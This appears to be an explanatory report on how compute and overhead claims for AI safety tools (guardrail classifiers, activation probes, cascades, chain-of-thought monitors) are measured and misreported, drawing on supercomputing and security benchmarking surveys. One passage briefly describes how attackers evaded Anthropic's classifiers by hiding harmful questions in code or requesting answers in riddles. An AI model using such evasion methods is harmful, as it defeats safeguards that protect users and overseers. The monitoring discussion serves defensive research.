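# Reporting Standards for Compute and Efficiency Claims in AI Safety Tools

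## Safety tools that use compute, and where the reporting rules come from

Reporting standards for compute and efficiency claims are rules about what a researcher or company must disclose when stating that a computation is fast or efficient. The most developed ones come from high-performance computing (HPC), the field of supercomputers, where researchers have argued since the early 1990s about how accurate measurements can give a false impression. This report applies them to claims about AI safety tools, which are software that checks what a large language model reads, writes or computes internally to catch misuse or bad behaviour. These tools need computing power of their own, and their overhead is the extra compute, time or money they add. Developers usually give overhead as a percentage of what running the guarded model (the language model being checked) alone requires.

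### What a token costs

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For each token, the model sends a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer combines those numbers with its parameters, the values learned in training. The intermediate results are called activations. Nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) for each token it reads or writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and gets about 8 billion FLOPs per token. The rule leaves out a term that grows with the length of the text. It also has to be adjusted for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral 8×7B uses 12.9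 billion parameters per token but has to keep 46.7 billion in memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

Memory matters because of how a model produces text. *AI: It's All About Inference Now* (Gschwind, 2025) explains that the model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. This phase, called prefill, determines how long the user waits for the first word. In the next phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, each depending on those before it. To avoid repeating work, it stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache. For every new token, the chip must fetch the parameters and the whole cache from memory again.

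Patel and Singh describe the consequence with the roofline model, a standard formula in HPC. The rate of arithmetic that a chip can reach is at most

min(P, B × I),

where P is the chip's peak rate in FLOPs per second, B is the number of bytes it can fetch from memory per second, and I is the number of FLOPs the program performs per byte fetched. Take LLaMA-3 8B, whose parameters fill 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, serving a single user. Each parameter costs two bytes of traffic and yields two operations, so I is about 1. On a chip that fetches 3 trillion bytes and performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, roughly the class of Nvidia's H100, fetching the parameters takes about 5.3 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic about 0.016. The chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data. Long texts add to the traffic: at 128,000 tokens the cache for this model would take up 17.2 gigabytes,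 more than the model itself.

Operators recover much of this loss by batching users together, so that the system fetches the parameters once for the whole batch. Batching raises throughput, the number of tokens the system completes per second, but it can also raise latency, the time each user waits. Users can't share caches in this way, because each conversation has its own. Whether prefill or decode takes more time depends on the workload. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that decode takes most of the time for short inputs, and prefill takes most of it once inputs exceed a certain length. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering spend almost all their time in decode.

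Two safety tools with the same FLOP count can therefore take very different amounts of time to run. A classifier that reads a finished conversation and returns one score processes the tokens in parallel. A monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict has to decode that reasoning one token at a time, which can take far longer.

### The tools and what they add to the bill

A guardrail is a classifier or other check that flags or blocks unsafe inputs or outputs. The most direct way to build one is to train a second, usually smaller, language model. Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One classifier read users' prompts and another read the guarded model's answers as they streamed out. Both looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help. A guardrail model adds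 a full pass of a second network over the text, and Sharma and colleagues reported a 23% overhead for their two classifiers.

Attackers then got around the pair by scattering a harmful question through a piece of computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles that looked innocent to a classifier that checked the answer without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, built an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its prompt. Red-teamers, people a developer recruits to attack its system, found serious holes in it about half as often per attempt as in the old pair, but it used about 50% more compute.

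An activation probe avoids the second network. It is a small classifier that reads the activations the guarded model has computed anyway. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the probability of harm at a given token is

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe on every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 FLOPs per token, or about 377,000. That is some 21,000 times fewer than Gemma 3 4B needs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, similarly puts the cost of its probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language model doing the same job.

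A probe adds almost no arithmetic, but getting activations out of a busy serving system and scoring them in time takes work that a FLOP count misses. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead at the company Reflection AI in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Attaching a probe with about 350,000 parameters to a large model reduced output throughput by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. The probe ran on an additional GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), and the 0.6% does not account for the price of that chip.

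A cascade combines a cheap check on all traffic with a costlier check on whatever the cheap one flags. If the two stages cost c₁ and c₂ per conversation, and e is the escalation rate, the share of traffic passed on to the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. Their production version put a probe in front, which escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and nearly all the compute went to the second stage. Because the first stage escalates a suspicious exchange instead of refusing it, a high false positive rate (the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged) is acceptable.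 The system with the Gemini probes accepts the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the uncertain middle, 8% of cases, to a language model. Under either rule, the compute used depends on the traffic as well as the design, because a service whose users ask many borderline questions will escalate more.

The remaining tool is a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of bad intent. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines such a monitor as one that takes the prompt and the reasoning and estimates some property of the final output, and measures its value by how much better it does than a monitor that sees only the prompt. The method works only if the reasoning appears in the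 text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed. The monitor adds a pass over every token of reasoning, which is often longer than the answer, plus decode time if it reasons before deciding. Monitoring takes even more compute for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. For this reason, Alfano and colleagues consider having a second model check every step of an agent's work often impractical.

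### How supercomputing came to distrust its own numbers

Around 1990, laboratories were choosing between two kinds of supercomputer. Conventional vector machines, most notably those made by the American firm Cray, had a few very powerful processors. The newer parallel machines linked hundreds or thousands of weaker ones. By the late 1980s their peak speeds equalled or passed those of the Crays, but this did not carry over to real programs. According to *Misleading Performance Reporting in the Supercomputing Field* (Bailey, 1992), the scientists who had to write those programs were under pressure from managers who wanted a justification for machines that had cost millions of dollars. Budget cuts were looming, and almost the first thing anyone asked was how the parallel computer compared with a conventional one. Reviewers shared the excitement about parallel machines and accepted weak comparisons.

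David Bailey of NASA's Ames Research Center first treated misleading performance claims as a joke. *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses* (Bailey, 1991) offered his colleagues mock advice on making a parallel machine look good. Four of the twelve tips take little knowledge of supercomputers to understand.

One misleading practice was to compare results in 32-bit arithmetic with a rival's 64-bit results. A 32-bit number has about 7 decimal digits of precision and a 64-bit number about 16, and on many machines of the time 32-bit arithmetic ran nearly twice as fast. The calculation looks faster partly because it is less precise, and for some problems the lost digits matter.

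Another was to time only an inner kernel, the small piece of code that does the heaviest arithmetic, and present the result as the speed of the whole program. Suppose the kernel takes 80% of the running time and a new machine makes it ten times faster. The other 20%, spent on loading and moving data, is unchanged. The whole program now takes 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its old time, a speedup (old time divided by new time) of about 3.6. Similarly, measuring only a probe's arithmetic can understate the resources needed to run the system around it.

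Bailey's satirical advice also included comparing with old code on an obsolete system. His example was "100 times faster than a VAX 11/780", referring to a minicomputer released in 1977. The ratio may be true, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between the new machine and its current competitors.

The last of the four concerned the conditions under which programs are timed. A developer could make their own program look faster by timing it on a machine with no other users and the rival's on one busy with other people's jobs, or by running both many times and publishing their own best time against the rival's worst.

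The other eight were mostly for specialists. They included hand-tuning your own code in a low-level language without mentioning it, leaving the Cray version untuned, increasing the problem size with the number of processors, projecting results from a small machine to a full-sized one, inflating the operation count, quoting flattering measures such as processor utilisation, choosing a wasteful algorithm because it keeps the processors busy, and showing a video if everything else failed.

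The piece drew attention well beyond the field, including a mention in the *New York Times*. Bailey was criticizing scientists, but some readers took the piece for an attack on computer manufacturers, partly because the magazine's editors had changed "scientists" to "vendors" in an introductory paragraph.

### From satire to rules

The 1992 paper makes the case in earnest, with examples from published work whose authors Bailey left unnamed. In one, a graph showed a parallel machine far ahead of a Cray on a defence problem, but the raw data showed the Cray ahead at every problem size except the largest. With 20 objects, the Cray took 16 seconds and the parallel machine more than 8 minutes. With 9,600 objects, the largest size, the parallel machine took under 32 minutes and the Cray over three hours, but the Cray's time was extrapolated for unoptimised code on one of its four processors. Bailey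 credits the authors with disclosing all of this in their text, but the graph was still misleading.

A second example shows why Bailey distrusted rates of arithmetic. One method for solving a physics problem ran at 1,800 million FLOPs per second and took 2,127 seconds. Another ran at only 318 million FLOPs per second but finished in 6.7 seconds, because the first method performed about 1,800 times as many operations.

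Bailey did not think the problem was out of control, and did not blame individual authors much, since colleagues and referees had passed the papers and the field had no standards on the matter. The paper proposes nine guidelines. *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations* (Bailey, 2009) restates them almost unchanged. Comparisons on a well-known benchmark should follow its rules. Authors should present only measured results, not projections, and should tune both sides of a comparison to a similar degree. They should prefer elapsed time to rates of arithmetic, and should base any rates they quote on the number of operations an efficient conventional program would perform. They should measure speedup against a well-tuned single-processor program, and say so if they enlarged the problem to suit the machine. They should disclose anything else that would change a reader's interpretation,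 such as 32-bit arithmetic, and describe the hardware, software, algorithms, tuning and timing method. The remaining guideline, which addresses the problem with the defence graph, is that abstracts, figures and tables should not mislead a reader who sees nothing else. Bailey offered all nine as defaults, which authors could depart from if they said so and gave a reason.

Hoefler and Belli (2015) proposed the fullest set of rules, twelve in all, in *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems*, after examining a sample of papers from three leading conferences and judging the state of practice insufficient. An experiment is reproducible if other people can repeat it and get the same result. In supercomputing this is often impossible, because the machine may be one of a kind or may have been scrapped by the time anyone tries. Hoefler and Belli therefore ask that an experiment at least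 be interpretable, meaning that the report gives other scientists enough information to understand what happened, draw their own conclusions, judge how certain the result is and perhaps generalise from it. This weaker standard suits AI companies' safety tools well, because outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's classifiers on its private traffic, but Anthropic can still publish enough information for them to interpret its compute figures.

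In brief, the twelve rules are:

1. With any speedup, say whether the baseline (the system one compares against) is the parallel program on one process or the best serial program, and give its absolute performance.
2. Give the reason for reporting only part of a benchmark or using only part of a machine.
3. Summarise costs, such as seconds, with the arithmetic mean, and rates, such as FLOPs per second, with the harmonic mean.
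4. Avoid averaging ratios; average the costs or rates behind them, and fall back on the geometric mean only if those are unavailable.
5. Say whether the measurements are deterministic, and if they vary, report confidence intervals, which express the uncertainty of an estimate.
6. Do not assume that the data follow a normal distribution without checking.
7. Compare varying measurements by statistically sound methods.
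8. Consider whether a mean or median is useful at all; worst-case latency, for example, may call for a high percentile.
9. Document every factor that varied, and the complete hardware and software set-up.
10. For parallel timings, report the methods of measuring, synchronising and summarising.
11. Where possible, show an upper bound on the performance that the system could reach.
12. Plot as much as a reader needs to interpret the results, and join points with lines only where values in between make sense.

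The satirical tradition has continued alongside the rules: Hoefler (2022), in *Benchmarking data science*, lists twelve more fallacies, this time each with a remedy.

All of these rules were developed for programs that are supposed to compute the same answer. If two codes solve the same equations to the same accuracy, the faster one is better. The 32-bit trick is misleading because it breaks the assumption of equal accuracy. Two guardrails, however, almost never give the same answers. One that uses less compute may miss more attacks or block more harmless users, and a developer can reduce the compute any cascade uses by escalating less. A compute figure for a safety tool therefore means little without the tool's detection and false positive rates, measured at the same settings.

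## How often papers misreport performance

Hoefler and Belli based their twelve rules on a survey of what researchers leave out of their papers. They sampled 120 papers published at three supercomputing conferences between 2011 and 2014, and found that their questions applied to 95 of them. Of those 95, 79 named the processor, but only 17 reported any variation between measurements and only 7 had code available online. Thirty-nine papers reported speedups, and 15 of these omitted the absolute performance of the base case, so a reader might learn that a program had become 50 times faster but not how fast it was originally.

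These are mostly counts of missing information. A paper may time its tool properly and report a correct average even if it omits variation or doesn't name its processor. The missing base cases are more worrying because a slow baseline makes it easy to report a large speedup, as Bailey pointed out in his joke about the VAX. Without the baseline's absolute performance, a reader can't tell whether that happened.

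### The closer parallel with computer security

Computer-security researchers have also surveyed their own papers, and their field resembles AI safety more closely than supercomputing does. Many of them build defences, which are additions to existing software that stop attackers from exploiting its bugs. For example, an attacker may trick a program into jumping to an instruction that its author never meant it to run next. A defence called control-flow integrity inserts a check before each jump that an attacker could redirect, and every check takes time. Like an AI guardrail, the defence adds overhead to a system that works without it, so the natural baseline is the same system with the defence switched off.

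Both kinds of tool are also slower when they protect more. Security researchers know how to prevent whole classes of attack if speed doesn't matter, so much of their work goes into weaker defences that are fast enough to use. Similarly, Anthropic's exchange classifier was harder to break than the earlier pair of classifiers but used more compute.

The parallel between security defenses and AI safety tools is imperfect. A security check inserted into a program usually runs on the same processor as the program it protects, whereas an AI safety tool may run on separate chips and may use more compute when traffic looks suspicious. The security papers discussed below had passed peer review at leading conferences, while many claims about AI safety tools come directly from the companies that build them.

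*SoK: Benchmarking Flaws in Systems Security* (van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues, 2019) surveys all 50 papers that met its criteria from four leading security conferences, 16 from 2010 and 34 from 2015. The defences had to be meant for everyday use, not offline analysis, and had to modify existing software, so that one could measure overhead against the original. Guardrails and probes on a deployed language model would meet similar criteria.

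Two readers independently checked each paper for 22 reporting flaws, choices in measuring or presenting performance that make a result unsound, incomplete or impossible to compare. For each flaw, they marked the paper correct, flawed, too vague to judge, or not applicable. They disagreed about 8 of the 50 papers, and only two of the resulting discussions added a flaw that one reader had missed.

Most of the list came from a web page on "benchmarking crimes" by Gernot Heiser, one of the authors. An earlier version of the survey, *Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018), used that term and has the same counts. According to a project page by VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, top security conferences repeatedly rejected the paper. When another conference accepted it, the authors changed "crimes" to "flaws" to avoid implying intent.

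### Twenty-two ways to get it wrong

The flaws fall into six groups. One is selective benchmarking, which means measuring only part of what a defence might slow down. Security researchers often use a benchmark suite, a fixed set of test programs, and a defence's overhead can be ten times higher on the worst program than on the best. If developers leave the programs that use memory most out of their published average, a defence that slows down memory operations will appear to have less overhead than it does.

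Improper handling of results covers mistakes made after measurement. Suppose a server is using 10% of its processor's capacity. A defence could double that to 20% without reducing the number of requests served, and developers who measure overhead as lost throughput would report zero overhead. On a busy server, the same defence would take capacity away from other work. Alfano and colleagues measured a small throughput loss for their probe, which had its own GPU, and that result could be misread in a similar way.

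Using the wrong benchmarks is a related problem. A defence that gives the processor more work will hardly slow a test program that spends its time waiting for a disk. Improper comparison includes running the "unprotected" program inside the slow framework that the defence needs, which hides part of the overhead in the baseline. Omissions are measurements that the authors should have made but did not, most often of memory. The last group is missing information, such as the processor type or operating system version.

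The table combines both years and, like the survey's headline figures, counts a paper as affected if it was too vague to judge. The last column summarizes what van der Kouwe and colleagues concluded from the cases they found.

| Group | Flaw | Papers affected, of those it applied to | Effect on the reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective benchmarking | Not testing where a slowdown is likely | 17 of 50 | Missing or too low |
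| | Unjustified subset of a benchmark suite | 29 of 42 | Often too low |
| | Too narrow a range of settings or data | 8 of 48 | Hides weak points |
| Handling of results | Tests of single operations passed off as overall performance | 6 of 24 | Mostly unknown |
| | Lost throughput treated as the overhead | 18 of 43 | Too low |
| | Bad arithmetic | 11 of 50 | Varies, sometimes too low |
| | No indication of variation | 40 of 50 | No clear direction |
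| | Wrong kind of average | 14 of 29 | Little effect, or too high |
| Wrong benchmarks | Needlessly simplified or simulated system | 5 of 50 | Unreliable |
| | Unsuitable benchmark | 10 of 50 | Too low, or protection overstated |
| | Same data for tuning and testing | 4 of 5 | Too few cases to judge |
| Comparison | No proper baseline | 17 of 50 | Missing, or usually too low |
| | Comparison only with one's own earlier work | 2 of 15 | Unknown |
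| | Unfair treatment of competitors | 6 of 15 | Competitors look worse |
| Omissions | Some claimed contributions not tested | 6 of 50 | Claims unproven |
| | Only running time measured | 23 of 50 | Other costs missing |
| | False alarms and missed attacks not tested | 6 of 19 | Accuracy unknown |
| | Parts of the system not tested separately | 4 of 25 | Source of gains unclear |
| Missing information | Hardware not fully specified | 11 of 50 | None |
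| | Software versions missing | 12 of 50 | None |
| | Individual benchmark results missing | 7 of 38 | May hide a subset |
| | Only ratios between overheads given | 0 of 48 | No cases found |

The average paper had about five flaws, and only one paper had none. The two most common flaws were giving no indication of variation (80% of papers) and using part of a benchmark suite without a good reason (69% of the papers to which this applied). Seven papers gave no meaningful measurement of running time for some or all of their systems. Half of the 48 relevant papers gave overheads without the running times behind them, which resembles the missing base cases in supercomputing. No paper gave only ratios between overheads, such as "half the overhead of a rival".

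Van der Kouwe and colleagues classed eight of the flaws as almost always a serious threat to a paper's usefulness. These eight, which come from all six groups, are failing to test where a slowdown is likely, treating lost throughput as the overhead, using simplified systems, using unsuitable benchmarks, using improper baselines, treating competitors unfairly, leaving contributions untested and omitting individual results. The average paper had 1.7 of these flaws, and only 8 of the 50 papers had none.

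The survey found no overall improvement between 2010 and 2015. In both years, papers were flawed or too vague in 30% of the cases where a flaw could apply, even though Heiser's web page had been public since 2010. The one significant change was that every 2015 paper tested all its claimed contributions, while 6 of the 16 papers from 2010 did not. The survey included so few papers from 2010 that it could have missed moderate changes in individual flaws.

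### Which way the errors point

The readers found about 230 clear flaws, leaving aside papers too vague to judge. A little over a quarter were of the kinds that most consistently make a defence look more efficient or better than it is. Of these, 36 were treating lost throughput as the overhead, unsuitable benchmarks or improper baselines, and 28 were unjustified subsets. About another quarter were missing variation, hardware details or software versions, which don't clearly bias results in either direction. The survey therefore doesn't show that published overheads are generally too low.

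Even the flaws that can make results look better don't always lower the reported overhead. Of the 12 papers with a clear baseline problem, five had no baseline at all, and the readers thought four others had probably understated their overhead by using a non-standard one. Unjustified subsets of programs are suspicious because the programs authors often leave out tend to have high overhead, but in some papers the choice seemed to introduce no bias.

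The size of the errors is also unknown. Van der Kouwe and colleagues did not rerun the defences, and they could calculate the size of only one flaw, the use of the wrong kind of average, which made overheads look too high. They could recompute the average for eight papers. In four the difference was under 1%, in three the published overhead was 2% to 16% too high, and in the last the kind of average the paper used was more than twice the correct one. Readers therefore cannot correct published overheads by a general factor.

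The authors found no evidence of deliberate cheating, though they mention pressure to stay under arbitrary limits such as 5% overhead. Carelessness explains much of what they saw, since many of the flaws are easy to fix. They estimate that following a short list of recommendations would have raised the number of flawless papers from one to nine. But careless errors can still favor good results if researchers look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. Conference reviewers may add to the bias, because a subtle flaw that makes the results look better could help a paper get accepted.

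Machine learning offers more direct evidence on the direction of misreporting. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, asked researchers how many GPUs they had used and compared the answers with their papers. Of the 140 papers with both figures, 46% had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15% had used fewer. The respondents explained that they had run experiments that they left out of the paper, or had reported only the set-up behind most of their results. A paper can describe its published experiments accurately and still leave out much of the compute that the project took, which is different from understating overhead.

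### What newer surveys add

Both older surveys predate modern language models. No one appears to have published a similar count for papers on guardrails, activation probes or chain-of-thought monitors, so the rate at which those papers misreport compute and efficiency is unknown.

The survey nearest in design is *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which examined 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. About half of them concerned the security or safety of the models themselves. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as testing a model on data it may have seen in training, or not saying exactly which version of a model was used. All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, and their authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. This suggests that work on AI safety is no more careful than the older security papers, but none of the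 nine pitfalls concerns cost.

Some guardrail studies are examples of good reporting. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) defines a guardrail's overhead as the extra response time and extra peak GPU memory compared with the model alone, avoiding the common mistake of measuring only time. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) gives the hardware, memory, latency and throughput of ten guardrails, with a margin of variation for the timings. A classifier based on BERT, a small older language model, took an average of 0.0120 seconds per prompt, plus or minus 0.0107. Readers could not tell from the average alone that the variation was almost as large.

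Machine-learning papers in general now disclose more than they used to. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, used a language model to search 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. The share naming a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share giving both the model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. The security survey found no comparable improvement. Still, readers can't estimate cost well from the number of GPUs unless they also know how long the GPUs ran.

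Hao and colleagues found lower rates in 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. About 17% gave the number of GPUs and 13% gave inference times. These figures are probably too low, because in a sample of 312 papers, their software found the number of GPUs in 116, while human readers found it in 172.

Sharing code has become normal. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, identified 9,018 papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran language models on their own systems, and 75% of these linked to code or a project page. In Hoefler and Belli's sample, 7 of 95 papers had code online. However, of 6,098 linked GitHub repositories, 460 were deleted, empty or without source code, and only 63% specified the software environment needed for the experiments. Among the papers without code, 36% named the inference engine, the program that runs the model.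 The engine affects speed, and Pape and colleagues found that it can also change a model's answers.

Performance claims can be hard to compare even when papers disclose their baseline. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) surveys 62 systems for running many customised variants of one language model on shared hardware. Twenty-seven of the papers compared their system with "vLLM", a widely used inference engine, but they used the name for at least five different set-ups. Some meant vLLM's own feature for serving many variants at once, while others meant a separate full copy of the model for each variant. The reported gains in throughput ranged from a few per cent to 57.9 times, but readers cannot use them to rank the systems because the baselines differ. Early authors often had no better option, since vLLM did not yet have the feature.

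*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes a related problem in which researchers credit a new algorithm with gains that come from better-engineered code. The same could happen when a developer compares a new guardrail that runs on well-tuned software with an older one that does not.

Kliukovkin worked alone, with a language model helping to extract the data, and a second pass changed at least one entry for about nine in ten systems. The counts may therefore contain errors, but the overall pattern is clear. Of the 39 papers that compared their system with another serving system, only 11 stated which version they used. These included 4 of the 25 peer-reviewed papers and 7 of the 14 preprints and workshop papers, so peer review does not seem to have helped. However, the preprints are mostly newer, so the difference may partly reflect improving habits.

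## What counts as the cost of a safety method

Van der Kouwe and colleagues surveyed 50 security papers and found that 23 measured running time and no other cost. Claims about AI safety tools can mislead in the same way, because a tool that is "cheap" by one measure may not be by another. A monitor may need almost no arithmetic and still delay every reply. Another may cause no delay because it runs on an additional GPU, which the operator has to pay for.

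| Cost | Usual unit | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | FLOPs per token | Time spent fetching data, starting programs and waiting |
| Latency | Seconds added to a reply | Work done on additional chips |
| Throughput at full load | Tokens per second lost | Delay to any one user |
| Memory | Gigabytes per GPU | How many users that memory could have served |
| Money | Dollars per million tokens | How busy the rented chips were |
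| Training and labelling | GPU-hours, staff hours | Everything spent after release |
| False positives | Share of harmless requests flagged | What each flag costs the user |

### Counting a probe's arithmetic

A linear probe on all L layers of a model with d activations per layer needs

2 × L × d FLOPs per token.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this formula to Gemma 3 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, which they describe as having 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The result is about 377,000 FLOPs. Running Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier takes 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

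Cunningham and colleagues seem to have used the wrong layer count and width. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemma 3 27B with 62 layers and 5,376 activations per layer. With those values, the probe needs 2 × 62 × 5,376 FLOPs, or about 667,000, and the ratio of the classifier's compute to the probe's falls to about 12,000. This hardly matters to the argument, since the probe's compute is still negligible by comparison. Readers can correct the figure because Cunningham and colleagues printed the formula and its inputs.

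An operator will usually care more about how much compute a safety method adds relative to the guarded model, which has to run anyway. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion FLOPs per token. The probe adds 0.0012% to that, and the 4-billion-parameter classifier adds about 15%.

### Why a FLOP count is only a minimum

Hoefler and Belli's eleventh rule asks authors to show, where possible, an upper bound on their system's performance. A FLOP count supplies one, because no chip can exceed its peak rate of arithmetic. Dividing the FLOPs by that rate gives the shortest possible running time. The gap between this minimum and the measured time shows how much time goes on something other than arithmetic. A developer who reports only the FLOP count is treating the minimum as the actual running time.

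A small probe can take far longer to run than its arithmetic alone would take. A GPU that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second and fetches 3 trillion bytes per second could do the probe's 667,000 operations in 0.67 nanoseconds. Fetching the probe's weights, at two bytes each, takes about 220 nanoseconds. The GPU also has to start kernels, the small programs that do the work, and each typically takes a few microseconds to start.

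If the probe runs one 5-microsecond kernel at each of the 62 layers, it adds 0.31 milliseconds per token. The 27-billion-parameter model takes about 18 milliseconds to generate a token for a single user, nearly all of it spent fetching parameters, so the overhead is 1.7%. This is more than a thousand times the overhead estimated from FLOPs. Engineers can remove most of this delay by merging kernels, but they need to measure latency to confirm that they have.

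Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba addressed this problem with *PGuard*, a monitor that reads activations from three layers of the guarded model and scores the text for 29 kinds of risk as the model writes. The stateless version scores the activations at each token separately. The averaging version also keeps running averages of earlier activations, and the recurrent version keeps a summary that a small network updates at every token of the answer. On standard test sets, the best versions detected harmful text about as well as separate guard models, but Lin and colleagues did not test them against attackers who adapt to the defence.

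The first working versions were slower than necessary. Some of the overhead was redundant, because the monitor computed a risk score at every token although the application only used one every few tokens. The rest came from how the work ran on the GPU. The averaging version updated its averages one token at a time, even for prompts that the guarded model was processing in parallel. All versions launched many tiny kernels. The GPU also had to synchronise with the CPU, which delayed the guarded model's next step.

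Fixing these problems cut the loss of output throughput on a guarded model with 122 billion parameters from 2.42% to 0.76% for the stateless version, from 4.55% to 1.53% for the averaging version, and from 3.48% to 0.92% for the recurrent version.

Much of the improvement came from changes that did not reduce arithmetic. In the recurrent version, copying the scores off the GPU without making other work wait cut the loss from 3.21% to 1.29%. In the stateless version, Lin and colleagues merged eighteen small matrix multiplications into two, and the loss fell from 2.29% to 1.17%. One of the merged matrices consists mostly of zeros, so this step probably increased FLOPs. Not every step helped on every model, and some of the smaller changes may be noise.

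Computing fewer scores reduced the arithmetic but slowed detection. If the monitor scores every tenth token, the model can generate up to nine more tokens before the next check.

### Busy machines and idle ones

Lin and colleagues report a final overhead of 0.82% to 2.26% on the 122-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, measured as lost output throughput. The range covers the three versions and three prompt lengths, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, with 512-token answers. Each test had 256 requests, with eight in progress at a time. They ran it four times with the monitor and four times without, alternating on the same machine, which guards against slow changes in the machine's speed. But eight requests at a time is a light load for a large server, and some overhead can go undetected under a light load.

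During decode, a chip serving a batch of b users performs about b operations per byte fetched. The chip described above can perform 1,000 trillion operations in the time it takes to fetch 3 trillion bytes, or about 333 operations per byte. A dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) would therefore need a batch of about 333 users to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. With eight users, they are busy about 2.4% of the time, and a monitor's arithmetic can run in the idle time. On a full server, the same arithmetic displaces work for users. This estimate ignores prefill and the key-value cache, both of which change the exact number.

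Lin and colleagues also tested the recurrent version on a saturated GPU, one with no spare capacity, where it added 3.6% to the cost of serving text. The detection score they report with this figure matches their results for a smaller guarded model, Qwen3.5-9B, which suggests that they used that model. With eight requests in progress, the recurrent version had reduced that model's throughput by only 1.28% to 1.55%. The two tests may differ in other respects, such as text length, but one would expect a larger overhead once spare capacity runs out. The monitor still compares well with a separate guard model, which raised the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the unguarded model.

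The choice between latency and throughput can also change which design looks better. On a model with 35 billion parameters and prompts of 2,048 tokens, the averaging version increased the time to the first word of the answer by 2.08% and reduced throughput by 1.19%. The recurrent version increased that time by 1.38% but reduced throughput by 2.89%. The recurrent version might suit a voice assistant better, while the averaging version might suit a service that processes documents overnight. These differences are small enough to need caution, since in one test in the same series the guarded model appeared to run 0.88% faster than the unguarded one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

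Memory is easier to overlook. The averaging version needs up to 2.7 gibibytes (about 2.9 gigabytes) of working memory per GPU. To leave room, Lin and colleagues gave the model and its cache 80% of GPU memory when testing the averaging and recurrent versions, and 90% when testing the stateless version. They gave the unguarded model the same share in each comparison. This isolates the monitor's effect on speed, but the baseline also runs without the memory that the monitor needs. The security survey criticised the similar practice of running the "unprotected" program inside the framework that the defence required.

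The difference hardly matters with eight requests in progress, because the cache is far from full, but it could matter on a busy server. If a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory and the model's parameters take up 18, reserving 90% of the memory leaves 54 gigabytes for users' caches and reserving 80% leaves 46. With 80% reserved, the server can hold about 15% fewer conversations at once, which a throughput test at light load would not show.

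### When the activations are not free

The case for probes assumes that the guarded model has already computed the activations, so obtaining them takes no extra compute. McKenzie and colleagues state this assumption openly. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to detect "high-stakes" conversations, whose text suggests that the model's reply could have serious consequences. They compared the probes with language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters doing the same job and reported compute savings of six orders of magnitude.

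Their formula gives 16,384 FLOPs per token for their preferred probe and about 16 billion for a monitor with 8 billion parameters, so the monitor uses about a million times as much compute. The formula seems to omit half the probe's operations, since this type of probe multiplies the activations by two sets of weights. Correcting it would halve the ratio without changing anything else important.

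The assumption that activations are free matters far more. Llama-3.3-70B needs about 140 billion FLOPs per token, so running it just to obtain activations would take nearly nine times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter monitor. The probe reads layer 31 of 80, so the run could stop there, but it would still take about 54 billion FLOPs per token. That is more than three times as much as the monitor uses, although the probe was supposed to use a million times less.

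Companies that use a closed model through its developer's interface usually receive text but no activations, so they can't attach a probe unless the developer offers one. They could feed the text to an open model and probe that model, but they would have to run it on every conversation. A probe on an 8-billion-parameter model would then need about as much compute as an ordinary monitor of that size.

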